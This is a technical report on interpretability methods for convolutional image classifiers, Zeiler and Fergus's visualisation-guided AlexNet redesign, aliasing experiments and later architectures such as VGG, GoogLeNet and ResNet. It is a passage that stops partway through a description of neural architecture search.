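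### Three ways back through a ReLU

A month after Zeiler and Fergus, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman at Oxford showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) that the deconvnet was nearly the same as backpropagation, which was already used to train networks by adjusting their weights. Backpropagation can also calculate a gradient for the image, which is how much a chosen response would change if each pixel changed slightly. At a convolutional layer, backpropagation applies the flipped filters, exactly as the deconvnet does. At a max pooling layer, it sends the value back to the position of the largest response, because a slight change anywhere else in the window has no effect. The deconvnet's switches do the same job, and the two methods differ only in how they handle the ReLU.

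Springenberg and colleagues then combined the two ways of handling the ReLU into a third, which they called guided backpropagation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives equations for all three. In the table, x is the ReLU's input on the forward pass, R is the value coming back to it on the backward pass, and [x > 0] equals 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The example has three units, with x = (2, −1, 3) and R = (−4, 5, 6).

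| Method | Value passed down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | [x > 0] × R | (−4, 0, 6) |
| Deconvnet | max(0, R) | (0, 5, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | [x > 0] × max(0, R) | (0, 0, 6) |

For the unit with an input of 2, the returning value of −4 means that a stronger response there would weaken the response under study. Of the three methods, only the gradient keeps this evidence against the feature.

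The unit with an input of −1 was inactive. Changing its input slightly would leave its output at zero, so the gradient blocks the returning value of 5. The deconvnet passes the 5 back, so its picture can include a pattern that came through a unit that was inactive for that photograph. Guided backpropagation passes a value back only if the value is positive and the unit was active.

In the conference version, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged their method's similarity to backpropagation. They also added a footnote saying that they had tried using the on-off pattern from the forward pass in the rectifying step, as backpropagation does, and had found the pictures "significantly less clear".

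This is a poor reason for choosing a method meant to show what a network does. If a unit responds to a faint speckle that no person would notice, an accurate picture of it would look like noise, and someone who chose methods by clarity would reject the one that produced it. Zeiler and Fergus later cited the pictures as evidence that the features are "far from random, uninterpretable patterns". But they had already rejected a rule because it made the features look less interpretable, so some of the order in the pictures may come from the method rather than the network.

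The gradient isn't necessarily right either, because it describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image, and a rule that departs from it might better describe the effect of larger ones. Zeiler and Fergus could have tested the rules by covering the parts of a photograph that each one picked out and comparing how far the response fell, but they reported no such comparison.

Other researchers, like Zeiler and Fergus, judged visualisations by eye. Erhan and colleagues regretted that they had no objective measure for comparing their methods, and Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation largely because its pictures were sharper. Later critics included Mahendran and Vedaldi, who in *Salient deconvolutional networks* called the deconvolution methods heuristic and the meaning of their pictures unclear.

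Simonyan and colleagues used the plain gradient, but to study the score of a whole class instead of a single feature map. For a given photograph, they calculated how strongly each pixel affects the score for "dog", took the largest absolute value over the three colours, and displayed the result as a saliency map. They also applied activation maximisation to classes by looking for the image I with the highest value of

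S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score for the class and λ sets the penalty for extreme pixel values. They maximised the score and not the softmax probability, because a program can raise the probability of "dog" by making the image look less like everything else. The resulting image depends on no particular photograph, whereas a saliency map belongs to one photograph, as a deconvnet picture does.

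Simonyan and colleagues also tested the saliency maps in a way that didn't rely on judging them by eye. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, although their network had been trained without any boxes. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose program had been trained with boxes. The maps clearly contained some information about where objects are.

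### What the pictures showed

Zeiler and Fergus picked feature maps at random from each layer. For each map, they found the nine strongest responses to the ImageNet validation images, projected each one back to pixels, and showed the resulting pictures next to the image patches that produced them. They saw a progression from simple patterns in the early layers to whole objects in the later ones.

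The table lists Zeiler and Fergus's descriptions beside a separate measurement of how useful each layer is for telling classes apart. To measure this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's output and tested it on Caltech-101 and the larger Caltech-256.

| Layer | What the feature maps responded to | Correct, Caltech-101 | Correct, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple edges and colours | 44.8% | 24.6% |
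| 2 | Corners, and edges combined with colours | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh, and printed text | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | Parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs | 86.2% | 65.6% |

The accuracies support the general impression that higher layers are closer to the classes, and they don't depend on anyone's reading of a picture. However, they don't test whether particular features respond to meshes or birds' legs. The gains are also less regular after layer 5. The output of layer 7 raised accuracy on Caltech-256 to 71.7%, but gave 85.5% on Caltech-101, which is no better than layer 5.

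The nine patches from photographs for one feature map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, because the objects in the foreground were all different. The projections left out the objects and kept the grass behind them. Anyone looking only at the patches might have given up on interpreting the feature map or invented an explanation based on the objects.

Nine responses are a tiny sample, though. A feature map in layer 5 has 13 × 13 positions, so it produces about 8.5 million responses over 50,000 validation images, and the nine strongest are about one in a million. The pictures therefore show only what activates a filter most strongly. Later layers mostly receive responses of ordinary strength, and the pictures don't show what produces those.

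Zeiler and Fergus also tracked how features changed during training by projecting the strongest response of selected feature maps at eight points between the 1st and the 64th pass through the training images. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper ones took 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that designers should let a network train until it has fully converged. This advice is useful when each run takes days and designers are tempted to stop early, although they could also have learned it by watching the error on the validation images.

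The 2013 version contains two tests that the conference version leaves out. In one, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs and measured how much the network's responses changed. Small shifts changed the first layer's responses drastically and the top layer's much less. The network's final output was stable when they shifted or enlarged a picture, but generally not when they rotated it.

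In the other test, Zeiler and Fergus checked whether the network treats the same feature in different dogs, such as the left eye, as the same kind of thing. They used five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and recorded which responses in a layer rose and which fell. If the network has something like a representation of left eyes, covering them should push the same responses in the same direction for every dog. In layer 5, the measure of disagreement between dogs was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for parts chosen at random. In layer 7, the gap nearly vanished (0.068 to 0.069 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.073 for random parts). They suggested that this might be because the upper layers have to separate one breed from another.

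The test used only five dogs, but it was better designed than the picture gallery because it replaced an impression about features with a measurement that could have shown that impression to be wrong.

### Covering parts of the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus offered another experiment as proof that the pictures are accurate. They moved a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, measured the total activity in the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They also measured the probability that the network gave to the correct class. They showed the results for three photographs.

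The first image shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The projection of the strongest feature map suggested that the map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" both fell sharply. If the face was hidden and the ball was not, the network classified the image as "tennis ball".

The experiment tested whether the network recognises the object itself or only its usual surroundings. In these photographs, hiding the object lowered the probability of the correct class, which would not have happened if the network had relied only on the background.

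The test is weaker as a check on the pictures, because it confirms only which region excites the feature map. Zeiler and Fergus argued that because the activity falls when the square covers the region in the projection, the projection must show what really excites the feature map, and that this confirms their other pictures too. But a crop of the photograph around the dog's face would have passed equally well. The deconvnet is supposed to do better than a crop by showing which structures within the patch matter, and covering all of them at once with a grey square can't show whether it does. Three examples are also few for a method that they applied to feature maps in every layer.

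The square itself can disturb the result. Grün and colleagues found that its colour affects which parts of an image seem important. Convolutional networks are also sensitive to edges, and a uniform square adds four, so other researchers filled it with random pixels instead.

In the other two of Zeiler and Fergus's three examples, the most active feature was not the one that mattered most for the answer. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class, "car wheel", depended most on the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with people, the strongest map responded to faces, while the correct answer depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explained the result for the hound by saying that the classifier uses several feature maps. That is surely right, but someone who had seen only the pictures of the strongest features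 would have guessed wrongly about what the network relied on.

### From seeing a feature to explaining a network

In the conference version, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that the deconvnet's main limitation is that it shows one response at a time, not the joint activity of a layer. This matters in the car and hound examples because the network's classification depends on how later layers combine the 256 feature maps in layer 5.

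Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, described three assumptions that people easily make when they look at such pictures: that the picture is typical of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that its behaviour is typical of the network. Any of these may be true, but a picture can't establish them. An attractive picture makes people feel that they understand, whether or not it is accurate, so Leavitt and Morcos advised researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

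They also showed how to turn such a feeling into a claim that can be proved false. The claim that feature-selective neurons "are the foundation" of a network's behaviour is too vague to test. The claim that such neurons exist is testable but weak. A stronger claim would be, for example, that removing the units selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and will lower it more if the units are more selective. The equivalent prediction for the dog-face map in layer 4 would be that removing it causes more errors on dogs than on buses. Zeiler and Fergus removed or resized whole layers in their own ablations, so they learned that layers 3 and 4 matter but not whether the dog-face map does what its picture suggests.

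Even an accurate picture can have several explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagined a translation program trained on sentences in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. If one of its neurons responds to every doctor, nobody can tell from those sentences whether it represents "doctor" or "male". The feature map that seemed to respond to grass is ambiguous in the same way. If the grass in all nine patches was green, the filter may respond to green, to fine upright lines, or to both together. Testing it on photographs of dry grass or a green wall would help to decide, but Zeiler and Fergus did not report doing so. Lee and colleagues want such claims to be falsifiable, to hold up when others repeat the work on different inputs, and to predict behaviour not yet observed. By these standards, the claim that this feature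 map responds to grass is still a hypothesis, though a good one.

So seeing a feature is not nearly enough to explain a network. An explanation would also have to cover how the earlier layers produce the feature and what the later layers do with it. Zeiler and Fergus can't fairly be blamed for not supplying all this in 2013, when few people had seen anything above the first layer of such a network. But they had argued that understanding networks would help with designing them, and a picture of a dog-face detector doesn't show how many filters layer 4 should have or how wide they should be.

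A designer may not need a full explanation of a network if a picture reveals a fault and the designer can trace it to a particular choice. Tracing a fault is easiest near the bottom of the network, where only a few steps separate a feature from the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus saw odd patterns in the first two layers of AlexNet and blamed them on the stride of 4. They reduced the stride and the size of the first filters, and the new network made fewer errors.

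## What the visualisations changed in AlexNet, and how much it helped

Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images. After studying their visualisations, they redesigned the network and reduced the error to 16.5%. They changed other parts of the network at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fixing the faults they had seen.

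### The faults in the first two layers

Many of AlexNet's first-layer filters responded to very fine patterns, which change from dark to light within a pixel or two. Others responded to very broad ones, such as a gradual change in brightness across the whole filter. Few responded to anything in between. Some filters were "dead", which seems to mean they had learned no visible pattern.

These faults are visible without the deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus needed only for the second layer. The pictures of that layer contained false patterns, which they attributed to aliasing, an error that occurs when a program samples a fine pattern at points too far apart.

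Suppose a first-layer filter passes over fine stripes, 6 pixels apart, in one photograph and broad stripes, 12 pixels apart, in another. The top two rows show its response at every pixel, rounded to whole numbers. The rows below show the responses that remain at each stride.

```
pixel                  0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12

fine stripes           8  6  2  0  2  6  8  6  2  0  2  6  8
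broad stripes          8  7  6  4  2  1  0  1  2  4  6  7  8

fine, stride 4         8           2           2           8
broad, stride 4        8           2           2           8

fine, stride 2         8     2     2     8     2     2     8
broad, stride 2        8     6     2     0     2     6     8
```

At a stride of 4, this filter produces the same numbers for the photograph with fine stripes and the one with broad stripes, so later layers can't use its output to distinguish them. At a stride of 2, the numbers differ. Distinguishing stripe widths generally requires more than two samples per stripe, so the stripes must be more than 8 pixels apart at a stride of 4 and more than 4 pixels apart at a stride of 2.

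Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, mentions that wheels in films seem to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second, which is an example of aliasing. The standard remedy is to blur a signal before sampling it. Fine stripes then fade to an even grey instead of looking like broad ones.

While training their own network, Zeiler and Fergus also saw a few first-layer filters grow much stronger than the rest. To correct this, they scaled down any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1. They called this step crucial but didn't report the error rate without it.

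### The redesigned network

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and their stride from 4 to 2. They also raised the stride of the second layer from 1 to 2, presumably because the larger feature maps would otherwise have made that layer very slow. The numbers of multiplications and weights in the table are calculated from the dimensions of the filters and maps.

| | AlexNet | Redesigned network |
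|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters | 96, 11×11, stride 4 | 96, 7×7, stride 2 |
| First-layer feature map | 55×55 | 110×110 |
| The same map after pooling | 27×27 | 55×55 |
| Second-layer feature map | 27×27 | 26×26 |
| Multiplications in layer 1 | 105 million | 171 million |
| Multiplications in all five convolutional layers | 666 million | 1,109 million |
| Weights in the convolutional layers | 2.3 million | 3.7 million |

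The new first layer applies its filters at four times as many positions, but each filter has 147 weights instead of 363, so the number of multiplications rises by only 62%.

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that the new network "retains much more information" in its first two layers. They gave no measurement, but the sizes of the maps fit the claim. A photograph enters the network as about 150,000 numbers. After pooling, AlexNet's first layer passes on about 70,000 numbers, and the new network's first layer passes on about 290,000. The extra detail reaches only the second layer, because that layer's larger stride brings the maps back to nearly the same size as AlexNet's.

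The pictures of the new network showed more distinctive filters, fewer dead ones and no visible aliasing. Top-5 error fell by 1.6 percentage points, equivalent to 800 of the 50,000 validation images. Luck in training is unlikely to explain the fall, since Krizhevsky's AlexNet and the copy were trained by different people and had nearly the same error, 18.2% and 18.1%.

Averaging five of the redesigned networks gave a test error of 15.3%, which was 1.1 points better than the 16.4% from averaging five AlexNet networks. Zeiler and Fergus reported a gain of 1.6 points, but their 14.8% error came from averaging six networks, one of which had wider middle layers.

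### Several changes at once

The redesigned network differs from AlexNet in at least five ways: the size of the first filters, the stride of the first layer, the stride of the second layer, the connections between layers, and possibly the rescaling of strong filters. (Zeiler and Fergus didn't say whether their copy of AlexNet used rescaling too.)

Of Zeiler and Fergus's changes to AlexNet, the added connections may matter most. AlexNet was split across two processors, which limited many filters to half of the maps in the layer below, and Zeiler and Fergus removed this restriction. They described it as affecting layers 3, 4 and 5, but in Krizhevsky's design it affected layers 2, 4 and 5. Their diagram shows no restriction in any layer. The added connections account for most of the new network's 444 million additional multiplications, while the first layer accounts for only 65 million.

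A network with this much more computation and 60% more convolutional weights might have beaten AlexNet even with the old first layer. Top-1 error fell from 35.1% to 33.1% on the training images and from 40.5% to 38.4% on the validation images. These figures don't show whether the new first layer was responsible, because a more informative first layer would have lowered both errors, but the additional weights could have done so too.

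Zeiler and Fergus could have separated the causes by making each change to AlexNet on its own. Training five such networks would have taken two months on one graphics processor, at about 12 days each. Instead, they trained ten networks with missing or resized layers.

### Removing and resizing layers

Zeiler and Fergus resized layers in both networks but removed layers only from their copy of AlexNet. All figures in the table are percentages.

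| Network | Top-1 error, training | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of AlexNet | 35.1 | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 22.1 |
| Without layer 7 | 27.4 | 40.0 | 18.4 |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 50.1 |
| Layers 6 and 7 with 2,048 units | 40.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Layers 6 and 7 with 8,192 units | 26.8 | 40.0 | 18.1 |
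| Redesigned network | 33.1 | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| Layers 6 and 7 with 2,048 units | 38.2 | 40.2 | 17.6 |
| Layers 6 and 7 with 8,192 units | 22.0 | 38.8 | 17.0 |
| Layers 3, 4 and 5 with 512, 1,024 and 512 filters | 18.8 | 37.5 | 16.0 |
| Both enlargements | 10.0 | 38.3 | 16.9 |

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that removing layers 6 and 7 "only gives a slight increase in error", but their table shows that it raised top-5 error by 4.3 points, more than twice the improvement from the redesign. They may have been thinking of the row for removing layer 7 alone, which did increase error only slightly, by 0.3 points. The table lists a training error of 27.4% for both changes, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

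Still, the surprise was reasonable. Removing layers 6 and 7 cuts AlexNet from 61 million weights to fewer than 12 million, while removing layers 3 and 4 leaves about 97% of the weights. Yet the error is nearly the same in both cases, so the number of weights in a layer is a poor guide to how much the layer contributes.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also describes the effects of other changes inconsistently. It says that changing the size of the fully connected layers makes little difference, but halving those layers in the redesigned network raised top-5 error by 1.1 points. It calls the improvement from widening the middle layers a useful gain, though this lowered the error by 0.5 points.

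Only one of the paper's two improvements came from a diagnosis. Zeiler and Fergus found the other, the wider middle layers, through the kind of trial and error they had complained about. None of the faults they described in the pictures suggested that layer 4 should have 1,024 filters instead of 384. Of the four resized versions of their network, three did worse than the original and one did better.

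### The 2013 contest

Zeiler and Fergus wrote in the conference version that this network, often called ZFNet, was "some way short" of the winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest, though many accounts credit it with the win. The winning entry came from Clarifai, a company that Zeiler founded that year, according to a company profile on IT World Canada.

ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists Clarifai and ZF, the team of Zeiler and Fergus, separately. Clarifai took the first five places. Its best entries had errors of 11.2% with extra training images and 11.7% without them. A team from the National University of Singapore came next with 13.0%. ZF was third among the teams with 13.5%, which it achieved by averaging five networks with four different architectures.

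The confusion is understandable, because Zeiler was the only member of the Clarifai team and one of the two members of ZF. He also gave a talk at the contest's workshop in December 2013, listed in the programme as "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks" (ImageNet, 2013), which is the paper's title with the word "Neural" added.

Clarifai's entry may also owe something to visualisation. In his submitted description, Zeiler wrote that a technique based on deconvolutional networks had made it clearer "what makes the model perform", and that he had chosen a powerful architecture on this basis. He reported that the network had 65 million parameters and took 10 days to train on one graphics processor, but he gave no layer sizes, filter sizes or strides.

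Calculated from its dimensions, the redesigned network in the paper has about 62 million weights, and the version with wider middle layers has about 108 million. Clarifai's network was therefore close in size to the first, but a single copy had a test error of 12.5%, about four points lower. If Zeiler achieved that improvement by studying visualisations, Clarifai's entry would be better evidence for the method than anything in the paper. Nobody can check this, because the description of the entry doesn't include what he saw or what he changed.

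Other entrants reached similar error rates by different means. Andrew Howard, a consultant who competed alone, started from the previous year's networks, trained them on more varied crops and colours, and averaged predictions made at several resolutions. His error rate was 13.6%, almost the same as Zeiler and Fergus's, and he doesn't mention visualisation in his description of the method.

### Independent tests of the first layer

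A year later, *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield et al., 2014) compared similar designs under the same training procedure. The "fast" network, with AlexNet's 11×11 filters and stride of 4, had a top-5 error of 16.7%. The "medium" network, with 7×7 filters and a stride of 2 like the redesigned network, had an error of 13.7%. A "slow" version, which also went back to a stride of 1 in the second layer, reached 13.1% but took three weeks to train, compared with five days for the fast one.

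In all three networks, every filter was connected to all the maps in the layer below, so the connections can't explain the 3-point difference. The width of the layers might explain part of it, since the medium network had 96 filters in the first layer instead of 64, and 512 in each of layers 3 to 5 instead of 256. Zeiler and Fergus had gained only half a point from a similar widening, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first layer contributed to the difference.

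Chatfield and colleagues' fast network beat AlexNet by 1.5 points, although it had fewer filters. They thought this was probably because they cut their training patches from the whole photograph, whereas Krizhevsky had used only the central square. If they were right, this simpler change helped about as much as the redesign had, and thinking of it didn't require looking inside a network.

Zhang tested aliasing more directly by adding the missing blur. Max pooling with a stride of 2 is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. A pooling window two positions wide turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1, but if the row moves by one pixel, the result is 1 1 1 1. Zhang blurred the maxima before discarding any, and the two results became 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

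He did the same for convolutions with a stride. In AlexNet's first layer, he calculated the responses at a stride of 2, blurred them and kept every second one, because starting from a stride of 1 would have taken too much computation. With these changes, AlexNet gave the same answer for two shifted copies of a photograph in 81.3% to 82.5% of cases, depending on the blur, up from 78.2%. Top-1 accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.69 percentage points.

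The redesign had lowered top-1 error by 2.1 points. Zhang's first layer sampled the image as densely as the redesigned one before blurring, so he should have recovered more of that gain if aliasing had been AlexNet's main problem. The comparison is rough, because his AlexNet was a different copy with a top-1 error of 43.5%, and blurring removes some real detail as well as false patterns. But it suggests that aliasing was a real fault with only a small effect on accuracy, and that most of the gain came from the extra detail or the larger network.

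Aliasing matters more for stability. Zeiler and Fergus had shifted five photographs and found their network's output stable. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving an image by one pixel can drastically change the output of later networks. For unusual images, the chance of a different answer was as high as 20%, even in networks with blurring. They explained that nonlinear functions, such as the ReLU, can create new aliasing after the blur. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) presents a design that also addresses aliasing from these functions, and its output stays the same even when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel.

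*An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) provides the cleanest test of the stride itself, using ResNet-18, a later network with 18 layers and shortcuts that let information skip some of them. With 5×5 first-layer filters and a stride of 2, its accuracy was 75.3%. Adding a blur to the first layer raised this to 77.0%, and reducing the stride to 1 raised it to 77.9%. The blur therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from a smaller stride in this network, a much larger share than Zhang's results suggest for AlexNet. The share may be larger because some of the test images had been shrunk severely, which makes aliasing more likely.

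These results support Zeiler and Fergus's suspicion that a first-layer stride can be too large, but the harm depends on the rest of the network. A wide filter can learn to blur the image without a separate blurring step. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021), adding a blur to the 7×7 first layer of a 50-layer ResNet made it less accurate, while blurring only at later strided layers raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5%. This complicates the repair of AlexNet, because shrinking its first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 left them less room to blur.

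Other paths through a network can also make up for what one path loses. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) reduced aliasing in the shortcuts of two 18-layer networks and tested them on photographs of flowers. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 hardly changed, but the accuracy of a similar network with fixed filters, which could not adapt to the loss, rose from 72.4% to 80.7%.

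Some recent networks work well with a first-layer stride at least as large as AlexNet's. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, begins with 4×4 filters and a stride of 4. Vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another instead of sliding filters over it, usually begin by cutting the image into squares 16 pixels wide, which is the same as a convolution with a stride of 16. Both are far more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet. A common vision transformer turns each square into 768 numbers, as many as the square contains in its three colours, so even a stride of 16 need not discard any information.

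## How better architectures were found after 2013, by hand and by machine

Between 2013 and 2015, the top-5 error of the winning ImageNet entry fell from 11.7% to 3.57%. The best-known networks behind that progress are VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. Their designers explained what had guided them, so their papers are a good test of Zeiler and Fergus's claim that people who don't understand a network can improve it only by trial and error. None of the three teams reported choosing its layers by looking at pictures of features. From 2016, programs also proposed and tested architectures, and some researchers came to doubt that anyone needs to understand a network if a machine can try enough of them.

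### Depth and small filters

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) varied the depth of a network and kept almost everything else fixed. Their VGG networks, named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, had 11 to 19 layers with weights. Nearly all the convolutional layers used 3×3 filters with a stride of 1, and every network ended in the same three fully connected layers.

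They used small filters because three layers of 3×3 filters cover as much of the image as one layer of 7×7 filters, with fewer weights. A response in one 3×3 layer depends on a patch 3 positions wide. Adding a second layer widens the patch to 5 positions, and adding a third widens it to 7. If each layer reads C feature maps and produces C, the three small layers need 3 × 3² × C² = 27C² weights, and the large one needs 7² × C² = 49C², or 81% more. For 256 maps, that is 1.8 million weights compared with 3.2 million. The three layers also apply the ReLU three times instead of once, which lets them compute more complicated functions.

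A designer can count a network's weights before training it, but the count does not predict the network's error. Fewer weights could just as well have made the network worse. To test this, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in their 13-layer network with a single 5×5 layer, and the top-1 error rose by 7 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the replacement changed the depth, the number of ReLUs and the number of weights all at once.

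The comparison of depths was cleaner. These are the errors on the validation images, in percent, for networks trained at a single image size:

| Layers with weights | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 29.6 | 10.4 |
| 11, with response normalisation | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| 13 | 28.7 | 9.9 |
| 16, of which three have 1×1 filters | 28.1 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 27.0 | 8.8 |
| 19 | 27.3 | 9.0 |

The two 16-layer networks differ only in the filters of three layers, so the gap of 1.1 points between them shows that extra layers help more when their filters cover neighbouring positions. Krizhevsky and colleagues had measured a gain of 1.4 points from AlexNet's response normalisation, but the table shows no gain from it, so Simonyan and Zisserman left it out of the deeper networks.

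Nobody had predicted that the gains would stop between 16 and 19 layers, so by the definition used in this report, VGG's depth came from trial and error. But the trials were careful enough for other designers to see which change had produced the gain. Simonyan and Zisserman found another easy gain by varying the size of the training images, which cut the 19-layer network's error from 27.3% to 25.5%, almost as much as adding eight layers had.

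The table also doesn't show that a bad choice of starting weights could stall the training of the deeper networks. To avoid this, Simonyan and Zisserman first trained the 11-layer network and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones. They found only later that a published recipe for random starting weights made this unnecessary.

### A motive from theory

VGG came second in the 2014 contest with an error of 7.3%, behind GoogLeNet with 6.67%. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. They started from a theorem by Sanjeev Arora and others about sparse networks, in which most possible connections are missing. According to the theorem, if a large, very sparse network can represent the distribution of the data, then under strict conditions a designer can build the best pattern of connections one layer at a time. The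 designer finds units in the latest layer that tend to respond together and connects each such cluster to one unit of the next layer.

Graphics processors are bad at sparse calculations. Szegedy and colleagues judged that even a hundredfold reduction in arithmetic would not make up for the time spent looking up scattered numbers. So they guessed what the ideal sparse network might look like and approximated it with dense parts. They expected most clusters to sit at a single position and fewer to spread over larger patches. Their building block, the Inception module, therefore runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling step side by side on the same input and stacks the results.

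The 1×1 filters also reduce computation. The first module receives 192 feature maps and applies 32 filters of 5×5 to them. Applying these filters directly would take 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 multiplications at each position. GoogLeNet first uses 1×1 filters to condense the 192 maps into 16, which lowers the total to 192 × 16 + 25 × 16 × 32 = 15,872, about a tenth. Such reductions let the designers make the network both deep and wide while keeping within a limit of 1.5 billion multiply-and-add steps per image.

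Szegedy and colleagues called it "still questionable" whether the theory had made their network good. The most convincing proof, they wrote, would be an automated system that used the same principles to build successful networks for other kinds of problem, with quite different layouts. They also admitted that they had picked the three filter sizes more for convenience than from necessity. In their conclusion they were bolder and wrote of "solid evidence" for approximating a sparse structure.

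The table of layers in "Going Deeper with Convolutions" gives another reason to doubt that theory determined the design. The paper predicts that clusters will spread out in the higher layers, so the share of 3×3 and 5×5 filters should grow towards the top. But the first module has 2.5 of these larger filters for every 1×1 filter, and the last has 1.3. The ratio goes up and down in between, so either the designers departed from the theory while tuning the network, or they never applied it strictly.

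The win also owed much to averaging. A single GoogLeNet applied to one crop of each image had an error of 10.07%, and averaging seven networks over 144 crops reduced it to 6.67%. A single VGG network did better than a single GoogLeNet, with an error of 7.0% on the test images compared with 7.9%, and its design was not based on a theorem. But VGG has 144 million weights, while the GoogLeNet layers that Szegedy and colleagues list add up to about 7 million. If the sparse-network idea helped, it did more to reduce the number of weights than to improve accuracy.

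### A puzzling measurement and its repair

If depth helps, the obvious next step is to add more layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, tried this at Microsoft Research and found that beyond a certain depth, networks got worse. An ordinary ("plain") network with 34 layers had a higher top-1 error on the validation images than one with 18:

| | Plain | With shortcuts |
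|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The deeper network also did worse on the training images throughout training, so overfitting, the usual explanation, can't have been the cause.

Kaiming He and colleagues pointed out that a trained 18-layer network could be extended with 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged, giving a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. So a 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one exists, but the training procedure was failing to find it. They suggested that a stack of layers might have trouble learning to pass its input on unchanged.

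The repair follows from the diagnosis. In a ResNet, a shortcut carries the input x of every pair of layers around them and adds it to their output:

y = F(x) + x

where F(x) is what the two layers compute. Suppose a pair of layers receives the responses (3, 1), and the best thing to do is to pass them on. Without the shortcut, the layers have to find weights that reproduce 3 and 1. With it, they only have to output (0, 0), and weights of zero will do that. If the best output is (3.2, 1), they have to produce (0.2, 0), a small correction. He and colleagues called this correction the residual.

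The shortcuts in these networks add no weights, so the comparison in the table is fair. They reduced the error of the 34-layer network by 3.5 points and left the 18-layer network almost unchanged. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, because shortcuts should matter only where depth makes training difficult. He and colleagues also checked rival explanations. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales responses during training and kept the signals from fading on the way through the layers, and the gradients showed no sign of fading on the way back. Training the plain network for three times as many steps did not solve its problem. The residuals in trained ResNets were also small, as expected if most layers make only corrections.

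Still, He and colleagues did not know why plain networks were so hard to train. They conjectured that deep plain networks learn at an exponentially low rate and left the question to later work. Their hypothesis also did not indicate when to stop adding layers. On the small images of CIFAR-10, a ResNet with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for one with 110 layers.

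The ResNets trained on ImageNet had up to 152 layers. The 152-layer network needs 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, compared with 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG, and on its own it had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images. Six ResNets with their predictions averaged won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%.

Of the three, ResNet best supports Zeiler and Fergus's belief that understanding helps designers. Its designers found a fault, worked out what kind it had to be, and predicted what would fix it. They used error curves and an argument about what a deeper network could do, and did not need to know what any feature in the network responds to. Zeiler and Fergus had written that understanding a network requires interpreting its intermediate layers, but understanding a failure of training was enough for this repair.

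One part of Zeiler and Fergus's AlexNet redesign does reappear in these networks. GoogLeNet and ResNet both begin with 7×7 filters and a stride of 2, though VGG does not.

### Handing the loop to a program

All three teams still tried out their ideas by hand. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, gave that work to a program at Google. They noticed that a designer can write an architecture down as a list of choices, so a second, small neural network, the controller, can produce such lists one choice at a time. Their search repeats four steps:

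1. Propose: for each layer, the controller picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). It also picks which earlier layers feed this one.
2. Train: the program builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10.
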